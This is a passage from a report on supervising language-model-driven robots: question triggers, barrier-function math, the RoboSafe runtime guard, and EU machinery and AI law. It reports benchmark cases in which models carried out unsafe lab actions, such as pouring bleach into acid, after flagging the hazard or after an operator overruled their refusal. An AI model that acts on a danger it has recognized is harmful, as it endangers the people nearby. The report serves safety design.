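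If the two checks tend to miss the same dangers, the person gets fewer questions but misses more of the dangerous plans. Asking the person when the checks disagree therefore works best when the checks have different information, for example when one reads the plan and the other looks up what is in each bottle.

### Asking when the model names a hazard

Under a flag-then-ask rule, the robot pauses and consults a person whenever the model mentions a danger. In *SayDo*, models flagged the hazard before 73% of the unsafe actions, so the rule would have triggered a pause before those actions. But in many of those episodes the model had already refused and the scripted operator had insisted, so asking again might not have prevented the action. The table covers the settings in which the model controlled the robot one command at a time.

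| Model | Unsafe episodes | Hazard flagged before acting | Acted only after the operator insisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 141 | 101 | 79 |
| Kimi K3 | 141 | 75 | 34 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 190 | 68 | 50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56 | 55 | 54 |
| All models | 547 | 300 | 217 |

A model that refuses usually gives its reason, so most of the 217 episodes in the last column are probably among the 300 with a flagged hazard. If all of them are, the models flagged the hazard in only 83 (25%) of the 330 episodes in which they carried out the original instruction without refusing first. The rule would have given a person a new chance to stop the robot in those 83 episodes. In the other 217, the operator had already had that chance and overruled a correct refusal.

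The rule would have helped least with Qwen3.8-27B, the model that acted unsafely most often, because the model flagged the hazard in only 36% of its unsafe episodes. The low counts for the two GPT models are less informative, since these models rarely show their reasoning. Their developer could apply the rule to the hidden reasoning, but a robot manufacturer that receives only the output could not.

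A model may also point out a hazard in chat but overlook it when carrying out a task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused to light a candle under a curtain in all 20 chat episodes but lit it in all 10 simulator episodes. In the published example, the model's reasoning before it lit the candle covered only which object was the lighter and which was the candle.

Flag-then-ask is easy to add, and it would have caught some cases in which a model mentioned a hazard and went ahead anyway, such as when DeepSeek poured bleach into acid. The number of unnecessary questions it would cause is unknown, because SayDo did not count how often models mention hazards during harmless tasks.

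### Fixed lists of actions

A developer can make a fixed list of actions that always need a person's agreement, usually because they are irreversible or could cause serious harm. The list applies regardless of the model's confidence or what its output mentions. SafeGate does the opposite, asking about a hazard when it is missing from its library.

The tasks in *SayDo* give a rough idea of what a short list could do. Suppose a robot must ask a person before it pours out a liquid, lights or heats something, or handles a sharp object. It would then have to ask before the hazardous step in six of the eleven tasks, including both in which bleach could mix with acid. Those six tasks account for 250 of the 547 unsafe episodes in the table above. The robot would also have to ask in the harmless versions of five of the six, such as when it pours away saline.

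Such a list misses the dangers in the remaining tasks. Putting a can of compressed air on a hot hob and putting a *Salmonella* culture in the wrong fridge are both "place" actions, and a robot that asked before placing anything would be useless. To catch these dangers, the list would have to specify the objects and their condition. It would then be a set of formal rules and would need the same accurate information about the room.

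### Too many questions

On-call supervision saves time only if questions are fairly rare. A person who can review 840 plans a day could approve everything that eight robots do. The same person could supervise about 12 robots that asked for help as often as KnowNo did in the kitchen, or 29 that asked as often as Derner's system did about household instructions. The number should be higher in everyday work, because instructions should be clear more often than in Derner's household test, where only 41% were.

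Unnecessary questions tend to come from a few kinds of task. In *SayDo*'s text-based control setting, the models left 47 of 60 harmless beaker-rinsing episodes unfinished but completed all 60 harmless buffer-mixing episodes. In most of the unfinished harmless tasks, the robot stopped to ask where to dispose of a harmless liquid. A laboratory could answer that question once, with a standing instruction about which liquids can go down the sink.

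Derner suggests tracking how often operators confirm an instruction unchanged after the robot asks about it, because a rising share may mean that the robot has become too cautious. The share would also rise if operators had stopped reading the questions. Before making the robot ask less often, a developer should check a sample of the confirmed instructions, or add some dangerous ones to test whether operators catch them.

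### What the robot should do while it waits

The safest time for a robot to ask is before it reaches a point where it can't wait for an answer. A robot that is unsure about frying should ask before it heats the oil. A trigger that checks the whole plan at the start can prompt the question in time, while one that reacts to the model's reasoning at each step may prompt it too late.

*Knowing Their Limits* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, explains that a humanoid robot needs power to keep its balance, so cutting the power makes it collapse, possibly onto someone. Researchers at the university and at Siemens instead had the robot return to a neutral position, standing with its arms at its sides. This can also be dangerous if the robot is holding something, is surrounded by people or is on a slippery floor. The researchers used simulations to learn when a humanoid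 can stop safely, and built a monitor that alerts the operator when it may not be able to. An on-call system could use the same information to ask its question while the robot can still stop safely.

The robot also needs a rule for when nobody answers. If it treated silence as consent, it would act unsupervised whenever people were busy, so by default it should leave the step undone and move to a safe position. When an answer comes late, the robot should check the scene again before acting, because a child may have come into the kitchen during a ten-minute wait.

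## Physical safeguards and the legal duty to supervise

A kitchen robot waiting for an answer must still avoid knocking over a child who walks in. Engineers can limit how a robot moves whatever its plan contains, so these limits work even when filters and reviewers fail to recognise a danger in the plan. Robot standards and machinery law deal mostly with such limits, which are older than language models.

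### Limits on force, speed and distance

The harm from a collision depends heavily on speed, because the energy of a moving arm is half its mass times the square of its speed. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kg has 10 joules of energy at 2 metres per second, but only 0.16 joules at 0.25 metres per second. A speed limit therefore makes the arm much less dangerous, but it also slows the work.

A force limit acts after contact, stopping the robot or making it back off when the force on its joints passes a threshold, as happened with AutoRT's robots. The right threshold depends on what the robot is holding, because a push that is harmless from a padded gripper can drive a knife through skin. Even a force limit may therefore need some information about objects.

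The simplest way to separate a robot from people is a fence. Without one, a sensor has to detect people early enough for the robot to stop. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while its arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The sensor takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to brake. In that half second the person covers 0.8 metres and the arm 0.3, so the sensor has to detect the person when they are at least 1.1 metres from the arm. If the arm moves at a quarter of that speed and brakes equally hard, about 0.36 metres is enough. In a narrow kitchen, people would come within 1.1 metres so often that the faster robot would be stopped for much of the day.

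An emergency stop lets a person halt the robot. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires one on most machines, but only as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".

### Control barrier functions

A fixed speed limit slows the robot even when nobody is near, whereas a control barrier function tightens the limit as the robot approaches danger. *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFER, a system that combines control barrier functions with a planner based on language models.

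The engineer first defines a safety margin, h(x), where x is the state of the robot, such as its position. The margin is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. If the controller sets the robot's speed directly, its command u must satisfy

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u + γ h(x) ≥ 0

The first two terms, L_f h(x) and L_g h(x) u, add up to the rate at which the margin is changing, and only the second depends on the command. The margin may shrink no faster than γ times its current size, where γ is a positive number the engineer chooses. As the margin gets smaller it has to shrink more slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all, so a robot that starts on the safe side of the limit stays there.

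Take a robot that rolls straight towards a person who is standing still, and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. If d is the distance between them, the margin is h = d − 0.5. Driving at speed v shrinks the margin at the rate v, so the inequality becomes

−v + γ(d − 0.5) ≥ 0, or v ≤ γ(d − 0.5)

The table uses γ = 1 per second and a planner that requests 0.8 metres per second.

| Distance to the person | Highest speed permitted | Speed of the robot |
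|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 1.3 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the controller chooses the one closest to the planner's original command, u_nom, by minimising ½‖u − u_nom‖². In the example, the robot moves as planned until it is 1.3 metres from the person. Khan and colleagues contrast this with older methods that push a robot away from obstacles even when there is no danger.

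If the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the margin shrinks even when the robot is still, and the limit becomes v ≤ γ(d − 0.5) − 1. At a distance of 1 metre this gives −0.5, so the robot has to back away at half a metre per second or faster. If a wall behind the robot prevents this, no possible command satisfies the inequality and the guarantee fails. It can also fail if the sensors overestimate the distance.

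Most robots can't change speed instantly, because their motors control acceleration. They need a longer version of the inequality, which takes account of how fast the margin is already shrinking so that the robot brakes early:

L_f² h(x) + L_g L_f h(x) u + Kη ≥ 0

Here η contains the margin and its rate of change, and K contains the weights that the engineer gives them.

Someone or something still has to choose the margin. In SAFER, language models write the constraints and a program converts them into barrier functions, so the controller can't enforce a constraint that the models leave out. Khan and colleagues had another model check the finished plans against 15 safety criteria. It counted an average of about 17 to 20 violations per task, depending on the scene, when SAFER used GPT-4o, and 6 to 13 when SAFER used DeepSeek-R1. A model's count is only a rough measure, but some of the criteria,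 such as whether one robot properly hands an object to another, cover mistakes that limiting movement would not correct.

### Checking each action before it runs

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a runtime check on each action just before the robot carries it out. A guard model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, runs separately from the planner and receives the instruction, the current camera image and the proposed action.

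The guard looks for dangers in the current situation by listing the visible objects and their properties, such as whether they are sharp. A search then retrieves the three most similar cases from a memory that starts with eight examples and grows with use. The guard reasons about the action and writes a short logical condition, for example that the robot must not be holding a knife, fork or hammer. An ordinary program tests the condition and blocks any action that would violate it.

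The guard reads the instruction at the start and writes timing rules to find dangers that develop over several steps. A rule can require one action to come before another (taking the fork out before switching on the microwave), within a set number of steps after it (switching the stove off soon after switching it on) or immediately after it. If the robot breaks a rule, the system inserts the missing action and lets the robot resume its plan.

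The researchers tested RoboSafe in a simulated home with three planners based on GPT-4o, using instructions from SafeAgentBench. The table gives averages across the planners. AgentSpec uses handwritten rules, and ThinkSafe has a model judge each action.

| Guard | Unsafe instructions carried out | Safe instructions completed | Long tasks with a safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% | 10.0% |
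| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% | 9.3% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% | 6.0% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% | 36.7% |

RoboSafe stopped only slightly more unsafe instructions than ThinkSafe, but its robots could still do their work. It did much worse on the long tasks, in which a hazard can build up over time. Nearly two-thirds of these still ended without a safe plan, partly because the planners were poor at long tasks. RoboSafe's eight starting examples came from the same benchmark as the test instructions, so it may also do worse with unfamiliar kinds of hazard.

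The published time is 0.15 seconds with a guard and 0.13 seconds without one. The 0.15 seconds covers verification and the action itself, but probably leaves out most of the guard model's reasoning time. A check as slow as the 20-second gate calls that Zhu and colleagues measured can hold back the next action, but it can't stop an arm that is already moving.

In two demonstrations with a small physical arm, RoboSafe stopped the robot before it swung a knife around and before it dropped a wooden cube on someone lying below. Both times the arm had already picked up the object, so in the first demonstration it was still holding the knife after it stopped.

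### A fast swing and a gentle pour

Suppose a laboratory robot has two dangerous plans. In one, it swings its arm quickly across a bench where a technician is working. In the other, it slowly pours bleach into a beaker of acid, which releases chlorine gas.

| Safeguard | Fast swing near a technician | Slow pour of bleach into acid |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Slows the arm | No effect, because the arm is already slow |
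| Force limit | Stops the arm on contact | No effect, because the arm hits nothing |
| Separation or control barrier function | Slows or stops the arm before contact | No effect if the technician is outside the protected distance, though the gas may reach them |
| Emergency stop | Works if someone presses it in time | Prevents the reaction only if someone presses it before the liquids mix |

An engineer could write a barrier function that keeps bleach at least 30 centimetres from acid. The mathematics would work as well as it does for the distance to a person, but the robot would have to identify the contents of each bottle. The same problem limits formal plan checks. RoboSafe's guard could also block the pour, but only if it identified both liquids and determined that they react.

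Physical safeguards can still reduce the harm if they act on the room instead of the robot's movements. A fume cupboard carries the gas away, smaller bottles limit how much can form, and a locked cabinet keeps the bleach out of reach. AutoRT's staff took the same approach by removing unsafe objects before the robots started. These measures work even if nobody recognises the plan as dangerous, although someone has to foresee the general kind of hazard.

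### When stopping is dangerous

Most physical safeguards stop the robot, which does little harm if it has wheels and is holding a sponge. But a humanoid that loses power can collapse and do serious damage. A 60-kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres releases about 410 joules, as much as a 5-kg weight falling from more than 8 metres. Even a robot that stays upright can create a hazard by stopping, such as a pan of oil left on a hot burner or a tilted bottle that continues to empty.

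Whether to stop therefore depends partly on how likely the alarm is to be right. Let q be that probability, H the harm from continuing if the alarm is right, and S the harm from stopping. If continuing is harmless when the alarm is wrong, and stopping prevents H, the robot should stop when

q > S / H

A robot that can stop harmlessly should do so at the slightest suspicion of danger. But if stopping in mid-stride with a pot of boiling water would cause half as much harm as the suspected danger, the robot should stop only if the danger is probably real. Developers therefore can't use one alarm threshold for every situation.

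The European Union's Machinery Regulation allows different kinds of stop. An emergency stop must halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and may trigger protective movements where necessary. A humanoid, for example, could crouch before the power goes off. In a normal stop, the machine cuts the power to its motors once it has come to rest. If it needs to stay powered for operational reasons, it must monitor and maintain the stopped condition.

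The regulation also requires that losing power or a network connection does not create a hazardous situation. If a robot's planner runs on a remote server, the connection could fail while something is frying. A hob that switches itself off when it overheats would protect the kitchen whether the robot had stopped, fallen over or lost its connection. For other hazards, the developer has to decide in advance how the robot should end each step safely, for instance by putting down the knife or setting the bottle upright.

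### What the standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary standards that turn general duties into specific technical requirements. In 2025 it revised ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its integration into a workplace. The new edition incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work beside people, including limits on the force and pressure that a robot may apply to different parts of the body.

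Neither part covers the risks of a robot that moves around, according to a proposal for a new standard published by BSI, the British standards body. The proposal adds that ISO 13482, a standard for service robots, does not cover industrial settings. These standards therefore did not cover the risks of two-legged robots moving around factories.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is intended to fill that gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In mid-2026 it was still a committee draft, so its contents could change. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

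The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover homes. It also leaves out the hazards of handling dangerous loads, such as acids and bases. If that scope remains, a humanoid robot could fully meet the finished standard and still pour bleach into acid.

Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that the standards lag behind the technology. In 2026, the US standard for industrial mobile robots gained a separate part on the responsibilities of users, according to ANSI, the American standards body. Separating these responsibilities is useful because a manufacturer can build a stop button, but the workplace decides how many robots one person oversees.

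### The supervisor in European machinery law

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. For autonomous mobile machinery, it introduces a supervisor, who is a person responsible for overseeing the machine, and a supervisory function, which is the remote link between them. Where this function is relevant, the manufacturer has to build it so that:

- The supervisor receives a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position.
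- The machine alerts the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention.
- The supervisor can remotely stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position and state, but nothing else.
- These commands work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working.
- The machine cannot operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

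The regulation defines the function as "remote non permanent surveillance", so no one has to watch all the time. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as able to ensure its essential safety functions without permanent interaction from an operator. The machine must also work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect people and obstacles itself, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. AutoRT had a stricter rule, which required supervisors to keep the robots in their line of sight.

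The last item on the list is harder to interpret. The machine stops when the function is inactive, but the text doesn't specify whether a person must be supervising when it is active. *The new machinery regulation is published*, from CEMA, the European association of agricultural machinery manufacturers, describes the requirement as "the possibility to have a supervisor", a reading that would benefit the association's members. But an alert that calls for a supervisor's intervention has little purpose if nobody is available to respond.

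The list of permitted commands also fits some forms of supervision better than others. Approving a plan could count as starting the machine, but telling it to use the plastic bowl instead of the metal one does not start it, stop it or move it to safety. A manufacturer would therefore probably have to treat this kind of on-call help as a separate control.

Other parts of the regulation make it hard to rely on human attention for a robot's safety. Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards or minimise risks through design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. They must also reduce strain on operators, including by avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. Reasonably foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations, and decades of research on vigilance make lapses of attention clearly foreseeable.

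Where relevant, the regulation also requires a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" to communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. A readable task plan could help meet this requirement. It is unclear whether a planner that learned before it was sold and doesn't change afterwards counts as self-evolving.

Household robots may fall outside the regulation, because it excludes many household appliances intended for domestic use. It is uncertain whether a humanoid that empties the dishwasher counts as a household appliance. A manufacturer that sold the same model to factories would need to comply for those sales.

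### The AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act deals with human supervision more directly, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limitations, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

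Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output. The Act does explicitly require this for remote biometric identification systems, where two people normally have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates and how machinery is treated. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Type of high-risk AI | Rules originally due to apply | Position after the Omnibus |
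|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the AI Act, such as biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in most other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, directly under the AI Act | Equivalent rules in the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |

Articles 14 and 26 therefore no longer apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect a list of provisions from the AI Act. The list includes the section containing Article 14 but omits Article 26. EU law will probably require a factory robot's manufacturer to make supervision possible, but it probably won't carry over the factory's duty to assign a supervisor. Member states can still set their own rules to protect workers who use machinery.

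EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, cautions in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on the exact wording of the Commission's additions. Until those additions apply, manufacturers must meet the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, including the one for a supervisory function.

It is also debatable which parts of a robot the new requirements will cover. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. A filter that blocks dangerous plans is intended to reduce such risks. A planner is meant to automate work, which does not count as a safety function, but it could qualify because its failure could put someone in danger. Even if the AI in a product is a safety component, the AI Act classifies it as high-risk only if an outside body must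 assess the product.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a change made after a machine is sold is a "substantial modification" only if it affects safety and the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. A scheduled software update that replaces the planner might not qualify, even though it would restart the count of failure-free plans.

### Who answers for an accident

One argument for naming a supervisor is that someone can be held accountable for an accident, even if that person catches few mistakes. The supervisor has a duty to act and the authority to stop the robot, so investigators can ask what the supervisor saw and why the robot was allowed to continue. Without a named supervisor, the planner's developer, the robot's manufacturer and the employer could each blame the others. A person who expects to answer for an accident may also take more care, or refuse to oversee twenty robots at once.

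The objection to a legal duty to supervise is that the supervisor may take the blame without having had real control. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person's role is to protect the technology and the company behind it rather than the driver. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, although federal investigators had found serious failings by both.

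Ben Green reached a similar conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable while shifting responsibility away from those who chose them. He proposes that an agency must first justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The policies he studied concern government decisions, where reviewers usually have more time to think than someone supervising a robot that is holding a tilted bottle.

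A conscientious reviewer who checks 840 plans a day and misses only one unsafe plan per 10,000 checked would still approve an unsafe plan about every 12 working days. Punishing the reviewer would probably do little to improve safety, because the error rate comes from the design of the job.

Holding people responsible for a decision is fairer when they had the information, time and authority to make it. An operator who is told that a tube contains *Salmonella*, and still orders the robot to put it in the reagent fridge, has made such a decision. So has the manager who assigns one person twenty robots, and the engineer who approves a new planner for release. A manufacturer could name the person who signs off each version of the planner, so that investigators would have someone to question even when nobody was watching the robot.
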